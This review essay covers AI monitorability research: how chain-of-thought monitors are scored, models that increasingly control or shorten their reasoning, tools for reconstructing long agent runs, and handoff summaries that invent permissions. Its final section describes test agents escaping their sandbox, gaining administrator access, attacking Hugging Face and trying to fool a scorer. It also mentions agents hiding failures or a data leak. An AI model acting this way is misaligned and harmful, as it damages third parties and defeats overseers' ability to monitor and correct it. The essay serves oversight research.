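Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. The first is the share of cases with the property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags, and the second is the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. If these are 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.76. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A monitor that flags everything gets 0, whereas its F1 score, as used in *PreAct-Bench*, would be above 0.

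The product of the true positive and true negative rates doesn't depend on how common the property is. Models differ in how often they cheat, and a comparison of their monitorability should not change just because one cheats less. If both rates are 0.99, the product is always 0.98. The F1 score would be 0.99 if half the cases were positive, but only 0.66 if 1% were.

For the same reason, the score does not show how useful a monitor's alarms would be. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs are bad. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a true-negative rate of 0.95 flags 80 of the 100 bad runs and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 14% of its alarms are right. Swapping the two rates leaves the score unchanged but makes the alarms even less reliable.

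| True positive rate | True negative rate | Score | Correct alarms if 50% of runs are bad | Correct alarms if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 94% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 83% | 5% |

A company choosing a monitor therefore needs both rates and an estimate of how often its agents misbehave. In most of the outcome-property tests, false alarms lowered the scores more than missed cases did. Guan and colleagues expect fewer false alarms in ordinary use, where most activity looks less suspicious than in these tests, but they did not calibrate their monitors on such activity.

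Process tests have no clear negative cases. A model that gets the muon's speed wrong, for example, may have chosen a valid method and made an arithmetic mistake. The researchers therefore set the true negative rate to 1 for these tests, which makes the score equal to the true positive rate. A monitor that always claimed to see a valid solution would get a perfect score, so they tested their monitors separately on handwritten examples that should not count.

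Noise can distort intervention scores because they include only questions where the intervention made the behaviour more common, which can happen by chance when there are few runs per question. During the training of OpenAI's o3, the intervention in a test of deliberate underperformance almost stopped having an effect. The monitorability score on that test also fell, probably because most of the remaining apparent effects were noise.

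In April 2026 Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of their datasets with a method that reduces this problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the released tests to a model called Beam, explains that the method uses one group of responses to choose the questions and a separate group to calculate the score, so the chance results that get a question included don't also raise the score.

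### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

Guan and colleagues showed some monitors only the actions in each run (the model's tool calls, their results and its final answer), some only the chain of thought, and some everything. Monitors that saw only the actions did poorly. Those that saw only the chain of thought did significantly better, whatever the model's reasoning effort (a setting that controls how long it reasons). Monitors that saw everything usually did best, but the extra information could also mislead them. In a few training runs, text in the model's final response, apparently meant for the automated grader that decides the model's reward, fooled the monitors.

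The advantage of reading the reasoning depends partly on the questions in the tests. The final answer to the muon problem may be just a number, which doesn't show the method, and a bare "D" doesn't show whether a hint influenced it. A data leak involves an observable action, because the agent has to send the data somewhere. The averages are therefore better evidence about inferring a model's reasons than about catching an agent that moves files.

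The averages also hide large differences between tests. Most models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", but in a test of whether models changed their moral judgement of a story to please the user, monitors rarely found evidence of this in the reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable reasoning of the models compared, although its actions were relatively revealing. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

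Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor, including during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. In the two large training runs that Guan and colleagues studied, monitorability rose at first and then mostly stayed level, largely following the length of the reasoning. Monitorability fell sharply when they deliberately rewarded a model for obscuring its reasoning, so the tests can detect at least an obvious loss of readability.

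Larger models do more computation for each word they write, so they may need to write down less of their reasoning. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models using amounts of computation that differed by a factor of about 100 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. When it compared the models at equal ability, a small model that reasoned for longer could usually match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation this requires, and also for the slight loss of ability from choosing the small model instead of letting the large one reason for longer. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

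Monitors can also ask the model questions after it has finished, such as whether it used the hint in a meaningful way. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly, and asking repeatedly improved it further. Most of the useful information was in the model's new reasoning about the question. Monitors that saw only its answer improved less, which suggests that models reveal more in their reasoning than in their answers. A reviewer could ask the billing agent about the link before deciding whether to let it continue. However, OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and considers the results preliminary.

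### Lower scores in 2026

These results suggested that developers could keep their models fairly monitorable by letting them reason at length. They did not show whether a model could change its reasoning on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. Its tests, called CoT-Control, combine ordinary questions with instructions such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. According to a news article (Bishop, 2026), thirteen models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't deliberately keep information out of its reasoning either.

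Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported much higher controllability for its new model. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of those with 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating uppercase and lowercase letters throughout its reasoning. The two earlier models got the answer right but did not keep to the pattern.

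Astra's reasoning was also less monitorable than Sol's when nobody had told it to hide anything. OpenAI attributes this mainly to shorter and less informative reasoning. The scores mostly recovered when Astra reasoned for longer, but not in every test. On medical cases that included a patient's opinion, Astra's reasoning remained less revealing, but its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's, so a monitor that saw only the actions did better with Astra. In some other tests, Astra's actions scored higher only because the monitor made more mistakes about Sol. Even monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

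When OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told recent models to hide misbehaviour, the models evaded some monitors more often than earlier models had. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that could see Astra's actions did significantly better than those that read only its reasoning. This reverses the 2025 average and fits the idea that reading reasoning helps most when actions reveal little.

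OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, objects that OpenAI's argument that Astra is better aligned relies partly on monitoring its reasoning. If monitors now miss more, a model could receive fewer flags without behaving any better, a problem that evidence from actions alone avoids.

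OpenAI believes monitorability fell because Astra is more capable, not because OpenAI trained it to change its reasoning or changed its design. According to the commentary, the fall is too large for greater capability to explain. Another possible cause is recurrent depth, a design in which a model repeats part of its internal computation before producing each piece of text, so it can do more without writing. But even by the commentary's account, Astra uses only a little recurrent depth, so this may not explain much.

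Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied possible causes at OpenAI by measuring controllability and the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, either of which could make a model harder to monitor. Models that had learned to predict text better in pretraining, and models with certain design changes, could do more without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. The first of these is surprising because, according to the commentary on Astra, OpenAI's March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability.

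Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, but acknowledge that their two measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction the models had to follow and the monitorability test used. A model that can control its reasoning will not necessarily use that ability to hide anything.

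AISI, a government research organisation that tests models before their release, found similar trends. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. When AISI assessed Astra for the system card, it warned that its estimate might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

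AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. It did not measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still considers the model's reasoning readable and informative.

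### Whether hard tasks force models to show their reasoning

One argument for optimism about monitoring, which Korbak and colleagues also make, is that a model cannot hide reasoning it needs to write down. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring fails when the model has already worked out the answer internally and writes the text only to justify it. They expected monitoring to work when the model needs the text to reach the answer.

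Several results support this argument. Dhoot tested it on eleven models in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out any calculation they needed to understand a hint. In Guan and colleagues' outcome-property tests, the clearest failures came from tasks in which every tool was broken and the model only had to lie about having finished, which takes almost no reasoning. OpenAI likewise found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required.

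The argument covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. It may never have covered the billing agent's leak, which takes five routine steps and probably needs much less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model that writes out all its reasoning on hard problems could therefore still be strategically opaque, because a harmful plan can be simple.

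Korbak and colleagues warned that even when a model has to write something down, it may leave out the incriminating part. The commentary on Astra compares the chain of thought to the notebook of someone plotting a revolution, who could write down train times without mentioning the revolution. Similarly, the billing agent might need to note file names and commands to complete the leak, but not the fact that the recipient is an outsider, so a monitor reading those notes would learn how the agent created the link but not why.

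*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, published in October 2026, shows experimentally that a monitor cannot always rely on a model's chain of thought, even when the model needs it to reach the answer. The paper distinguishes three levels at which a model needs its chain of thought and reports monitoring failures at all three. Evaluators therefore still have to test whether the text reveals the specific property that matters. The experiments covered four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so they do not show how often such failures happen in the most advanced models.

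### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can run few of these tests, because many developers provide only summaries of their models' reasoning. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that AI companies develop and publish standard monitorability tests. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose what developers should report. They divide successful monitoring into five conditions and choose one indicator for each from 21 candidates.

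| Condition | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model produces a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | Access to the full reasoning, and details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read the reasoning | A rating of how easily a person can follow it |
| The reasoning reflects the model's actual computation | Scores on a range of faithfulness tests |
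| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| Reading the reasoning adds something to watching the actions | The difference in performance between monitors with and without the reasoning |

The first indicator makes it possible to check the others, since nobody can reproduce a readability or detection score without the reasoning text. Companies have reason to withhold that text, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information, so the proposal limits access to qualified outsiders.

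Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one of them, so full disclosure seems feasible. The companies mostly used their own private tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Davies and Bearman's proposal would not entirely solve this problem, because it lets each company choose its tests. They allow this choice to leave room for better methods and make the indicators harder to game, but a company could also switch to a test on which its new model looks better. Reporting results from both the old and new tests for at least one model would make such a change visible.

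They also hope that disclosure will discourage companies from letting monitorability decline. But OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability, received considerable criticism, and released the model anyway. Good scores also don't guarantee that anyone reads the reasoning. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 if the system had been running.

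The five indicators would not measure how early a monitor can tell what an agent is planning. A monitor that recognised every leak only after the agent had sent the link would get a perfect detection score. Developers could report how many steps before the harm the monitor raised its alarm, and whether it had identified the agent's goal by then.

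## Following a coding agent through a long run

Someone who leaves a coding agent to fix a bug may come back hours later to thousands of lines of messages, commands and test results. Reading them all could take longer than fixing the bug. The reader can save time by comparing the run with a plan the agent received at the start, or by reading a reconstruction, made after the run, that selects and organises the important parts.

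### Scoring how closely an agent follows a plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model inspect and edit code. Its instructions include a four-phase plan: read the relevant files (navigation), write a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), edit the code (patch), and run new tests to check the fix (validation). The researchers assigned each action to a phase using fixed rules. Two people also labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the rule-based ones almost perfectly.

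Each run gets three scores:

- Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order compliance (POC) is the largest number of planned phases that first occur in the right order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls below 1 if the agent does something outside the plan.

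Overall plan compliance is their geometric mean, (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

In one run, the agent wrote tests before reading the code, then patched and validated, but didn't fix the bug. Three of the four phases were in the right order, so its order compliance was 0.75. If it did nothing outside the plan, its overall score was 0.91. Another agent, which also failed to fix its bug, read the code, patched it and submitted the patch untested. It skipped two phases, so its phase and order compliance were both 0.5, which gives an overall score of 0.63.

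Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs with four models and eight versions of the instructions. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. These are the average compliance scores when the program repeated the standard plan every five steps:

| Model | Solved tasks | Unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
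| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The reminders improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance but made little difference to the other models' scores. All four models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may comply better or worse.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents often kept reading and patching without reaching validation. This comparison uses only 31 tasks because the researchers excluded 235 others that no model had solved with the standard plan. It is therefore weak evidence about the hardest tasks, where a reader might need the most help.

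Liu and colleagues' results support a benefit from following the plan for only two agents, although they conclude that it helps all of them. When given the standard plan once, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more on tasks they solved than on tasks they failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference, and GPT-5 mini complied slightly more on the tasks it failed, though this could be chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy tasks and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so difficulty may have hidden any benefit. For DeepSeek-R1, part of the link between compliance and success may come from runs that broke down. Under several altered plans, it ended hundreds of runs early with malformed commands, and such runs both skip phases and fail.

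An agent can receive a plan without following it. All four models solved fewer tasks when the researchers removed the plan, including DeepSeek-R1, which had followed it least. The models did even worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. Developers who force agents to follow a plan closely to make their runs easier to read might therefore lose performance if the plan is bad.

### Why a followed plan may not be the whole plan

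A plan makes a run easier to check because the reader knows what kind of step should come next. A reader who expects a failing test before the patch can notice if it's missing without studying the code. But the plan's phases only describe what the agent is doing, not why. Any edit to the application's code counts as patching, so an agent that fixed the bug and added a back door at the same time could get a perfect score.

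Phase fidelity is only a limited check on extra steps. With four planned phases, one additional kind of activity lowers it to 4/5 (0.8), whether the agent does it once or fifty times. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, which the standard plan did not mention. This was harmless and probably useful, but even in these ordinary runs the stated plan did not cover everything the agents did.

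High compliance also doesn't show that the agent was using the plan. Without a plan in its instructions, Devstral-small went through the four phases in most runs, probably because it had learned this routine in training. When the researchers changed the plan to put reproduction after patching, the model often kept to the original order.

The goal-plan-action (GPA) framework in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores separately whether the agent met the user's goal, whether its plan was good and whether its actions followed the plan. It doesn't treat following the plan as evidence of a good result, because an agent can follow a bad plan perfectly. An agent could also do well on all three scores while leaking data, although a further score for unnecessary actions might reveal this.

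Liu and colleagues use fixed rules to compare an agent's actions with a plan from the developers. Jia and colleagues use language models to compare them with the agent's own plan. On 59 runs by research agents, six specialised judges together found 95% of the 281 errors that people had marked and located 86%. A single general judge found 55% and located 49%. Six judges have more chances to flag an error, so the comparison somewhat favours them. The judge for plan adherence found 89% of the relevant errors, but only 52% of its flags matched a marked error. Some of the other flags were real errors that people had missed.

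The framework couldn't score plan adherence on a set of coding runs because the agent hadn't written an explicit plan. A reader of these runs has to work out afterwards what the agent decided.

Even when an agent follows its plan, the choices that matter may be too detailed for the plan to cover. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who regularly used coding agents for research, with runs that could last more than 19 hours. One engineer confirmed that an agent had followed the intended plan, but later found an implementation error that had affected the result. Another participant discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

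### Finding the decisions a user would want to check

A useful reconstruction has to pick out choices like the limit of 20 samples from everything else in the log. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether language models can do this. It has three parts, with 100 examples each:

- For omitted requirements, the researchers deleted several requirements from a software project's description. The model has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text doesn't specify.
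- For changed behaviour, they made five changes to a project that contradict its description but pass its existing tests. The model has to find and explain them.
- For real sessions, they used logs in which a user had objected to something a coding agent did. The model sees the log up to that point and has to name the decision.

They also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which reorganises the material before the model reads it. For a session log, a program groups the entries into units, each containing a user's request, the agent's actions and its response. It then groups the units by task and links related tasks. It does this without a language model, and each item keeps a reference to the original log entry so that a reader can check it.

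These are average scores for eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other language models judged whether each model had identified the decision, and fixed rules checked whether it had found the evidence.

| Part | Decision: original material | Decision: graph | Evidence: original material | Evidence: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Changed behaviour | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
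| Real sessions | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph helped more with finding evidence than with understanding decisions. Sun and colleagues examined why three of the models still failed on 55 to 59 of the 100 real sessions. In every failure, the model's context contained the relevant log entries. Better retrieval alone would not have fixed these cases, because the model also had to identify which entries mattered.

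Longer logs made it harder to cite the right evidence. Without the graph, the same three models did so in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. The graph raised their success rate in the longest third to 53%.

The main test always contained a decision worth reporting, so it could not measure false alarms. A separate test did so with 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that did not. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with a decision worth reporting but also 84% of those without one, so its alerts would hardly help a reader choose what to check. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively.

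Users can object only to decisions they notice, so the real sessions probably underrepresent the choices that are hardest to see, which matter most for strategic opacity. The changed-behaviour part compensates for some of this, because the researchers knew where the changes were even if no user would have spotted them.

In a small demonstration, the researchers ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on each of five research tasks, once with access to the graph and once without. In one task, Codex improved a classifier by adding 80 training examples, 8 of which came from the test data. Without the graph, Codex reported the improvement and did not mention the leak. With the graph, it traced the examples to their source, told the user and kept the original classifier. Five pairs of runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

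### A live view of the run

*Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) presents a system that updates a short view of a run as it happens. The system records each event, keeps running totals such as files touched and tools used, and produces a page with the goal, current activity, warnings and links to the underlying events.

The view was tested on 12 real sessions with 70 questions, such as which files the agent had touched, which tool it had used most and what the user had last asked for. Two language models read either the view or the end of the raw log. With the view, they answered 85% and 87% of the questions correctly. With the raw log, the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, answered 48% correctly while reading about 14 times as much text.

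The comparison heavily favored the view. The raw-log reader could see only 100,000 characters, or about 1% of a typical log. It scored at most 0.20 on naming the files touched during the whole run, but 0.83 on the user's latest request, which was usually near the end. The system's designers had also written the questions around facts that the view displays by name. A simple program could have read nearly all the answers directly from the system's records.

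Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge this and treat the savings in text and cost as the more general result, as long as the view covers what the reader wants to know. None of the questions were about why the agent had done something, so the test shows that a good summary can make facts about a run easy to find, but not that it makes the agent's plan easy to infer.

A correct summary can still mislead its reader. The system also gives a version of the view to the agent, which in one experiment had to add up numbers from 120 files. In five of 30 runs, the view showed the right total, but the agent then added a number that the total already included. When the designers changed the view to show which files each total covered, all five runs succeeded. Observers could easily make the same mistake with a summary that doesn't show what it covers.

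### How people used Atlas

Suh and colleagues built Atlas for people returning to a long research run. It displays the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. Users can move from any result to the decision that produced it, and can also arrange the results as a table, timeline or graph.

The researchers tested Atlas with 14 people who used AI agents in their work. Each person reviewed two runs on their own research questions, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments.

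Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for understanding what the agent had decided and why, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. Thirteen of the 14 participants reported a lower workload with Atlas, and the median fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. The ordinary workspace contained the same rejected and postponed directions, but participants had trouble finding them in the transcript. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to "not information availability but legibility".

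These ratings show that participants felt they understood the runs better, but the study did not measure whether they found more errors or correctly explained more of the agent's decisions. Some participants found the two workspaces equally useful for judging whether the findings answered the research question, and three found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary one.

Six participants then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but learned from the tree that the agent had failed to get the intended dataset, a failure that was already in the log. Two others couldn't find the reasons for a choice between branches. A tree can display only the alternatives and reasons that the run recorded, so an agent that didn't disclose a harmful purpose could still leave a tidy and convincing tree.

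### False permissions in handoff summaries

Some summaries also affect what an agent does next. When a run becomes too long for a model to process at once, many agents write a handoff summary and discard most of the earlier history. The next instance of the model, or successor, continues from it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examines how often these summaries misstate what the agent may do. In one case, someone had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn the approval. The summary described the approval as valid but conditional, and the successor renamed the folder in two of four runs.

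Chu used simulated office and coding tasks with a complete record of permissions. In about 2,100 summaries from two small models, these were the shares with a confirmed error:

| Model | False permission | False restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The true rates may be higher, because a rule-based filter first chose which summaries to check and may have missed some errors.

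To test whether the false sentences changed the successors' behaviour, Chu restarted successors from the same point with those sentences replaced by harmless filler. For summaries with a false permission, this reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. When Chu replaced other sentences instead, 25 runs had unauthorised actions, and successors that received the full history took none. Chu chose to combine these results after seeing them, and in a later set the reduction was smaller, from 17 to 11 out of 48. Evidence that false restrictions changed behaviour was weaker, and the main planned test found no significant effect.

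Changing one line of the agents' instructions prevented many false restrictions. The original line was "Some actions need approval." The new line limited this to actions for which the rules or the user's request required approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The change did not significantly affect unauthorised actions, which are the more dangerous problem.

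Chu also cites reports from OpenAI about its models during training. In one case, a successor followed restrictions that the earlier instance had invented. Some summaries included instructions for the successor to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says that better grading lowered the rate in later training.

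If the billing agent wrongly wrote in its summary that IT had approved external links, its successor might send one without intending to leak the records. This would be unplanned drift, but a reviewer who read the same summary would think the link was authorised. Reviewers should therefore check permissions against the original record, not the agent's summary.

### Judging the agent and the summary separately

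Plan legibility depends on what the observer sees, so a developer could raise an agent's score by improving the summaries of its runs without making its behaviour any clearer. Evaluators should therefore use the same format when comparing agents and the same set of runs when comparing formats. In both cases, they need to check observers' answers against the full log.

Of these studies, only *Atlas* tested how people used a reconstruction. The tests of AgentMonBench and the live view used language models as readers. People checked AgentMonBench's reference answers but did not attempt its tasks, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

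Chu's error rates also come from AI readers, two copies of the same Claude model that usually agreed with each other. Chu read 60 of the items without seeing their labels and confirmed six of the seven errors that both copies had found, but also marked 12 errors that the copies had not confirmed. Close agreement between two copies of a model is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Results from model readers are still useful because models often read these runs in practice. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had to rely on models, and some researchers use weaker models to test whether a stronger model's reasoning is understandable. But these results can't show that people would understand a run equally well. A direct test could give people and models the same runs, some with a hidden change of purpose, and compare how early each group notices the change when reading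 the raw log and when reading a reconstruction.

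## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Hundreds of agents took part and discussed what they were doing on a shared message board and in their chains of thought. Even so, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, a week after it ended.

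Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

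### How the attack began

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. But they all used the same internal store of software packages, and on July 8 some of them discovered they could leave each other notes there. An agent with an impossible task asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over 1,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack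 on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents soon worked out the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They looked for ways to fool this check, and many hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI's scorer had no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". An observer who assumed the agents knew there was no check would have had trouble explaining the attack, because an agent only had to submit its flag to get a high score.

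| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other notes and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed both |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the package store | Staff followed up an alert, found the agents using the store as a message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the break-in, rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and restarted the tests |
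| July 8–10 | Started a new board and found Hugging Face logins exposed online | Noticed nothing |
| July 11–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Noticed nothing |
| July 16–17 | | Learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and asked whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
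| July 20–21 | | Linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and announced it publicly |

### A plan spread over many agents

No single agent seems to have planned the attack from the beginning. On July 9, the agent that had started the board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had a login. Another agent found working logins the next day, and early on July 11 it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. A third agent confirmed this. A fourth dropped its own project and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. That afternoon, a fifth agent ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and began directing the others. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

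The agents also passed work down through several levels. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of one coordinator, which sent hundreds, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs had received an assignment that led back to this coordinator. The coordinator mostly worked on making cheating look legitimate and was not one of the main organisers of the attack, so this figure shows how far one agent's plans could spread, not how many agents it sent to attack Hugging Face.

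An agent's run could show what it had been asked to do without showing why. The hardest runs to explain would have been those in which agents sacrificed their own tasks. Some of the group's experiments to learn about the scorer required an agent to end its run or risk losing the program it needed for its task. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers that had almost used up their computing budgets, but the group also persuaded one agent with a very large remaining budget to volunteer. An observer who assumed that each agent was trying to complete its own task could not have explained these choices. In Sreedharan and colleagues' terms, the observer's belief would have shifted towards M₀, or "none of the above", without the observer learning that the agent was serving someone else's plan.

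Spreading the plan over many agents made it opaque, but there is little sign that the agents did so to hide it. The coordinator said it organised the work because there were "too many duplicate efforts". It also wasn't a clear case of strategic opacity, because many of the individual actions, such as using a stranger's login, looked unacceptable even without an understanding of the larger plan. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave some of the runs to a model that reviews risky actions in its coding product, and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

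### Messages full of private labels

An agent started the new board with the message "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". It wanted suggestions because it had concluded that its task was impossible, as the rest of the program never used the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit. Other agents often understood messages like this immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that they shared enough context to do so because they were copies of the same or similar models and had the same or similar tasks.

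The investigators had much more trouble. They first thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of some large project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. The agents also gave ordinary words special meanings. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag by an illegitimate route, because they expected the scorer to reject the flag. One agent urged a poisoned agent to sacrifice its task because the "oracle" would save hundreds of others. Judging from context, the investigators believe "oracle" meant the information from the experiment.

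These messages were opaque to people but fairly legible to other agents. The board limited the length of each message, which gave the agents an ordinary reason to abbreviate. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, so there is no good reason to call the labels deceptive.

The agents sometimes confused each other too. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off a response it had not intended. Several agents then started signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A monitor that relied on names alone could have attributed an assignment to the wrong agent.

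### Frank reasoning that nobody read

The chains of thought were often much clearer about what the agents were doing. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended. They found none that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

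These doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another, which probably did take part, vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of these agents did so. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to reach anyone, and some reported problems to the message board instead.

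The main problem was a failure to read the agents' chains of thought, because OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents rather than on research tests like these. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but the outside investigators did not check it. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which would be especially useful because agents in ExploitGym are told to hack things. A monitor has to distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking a company, and both will write about weaknesses and stolen data.

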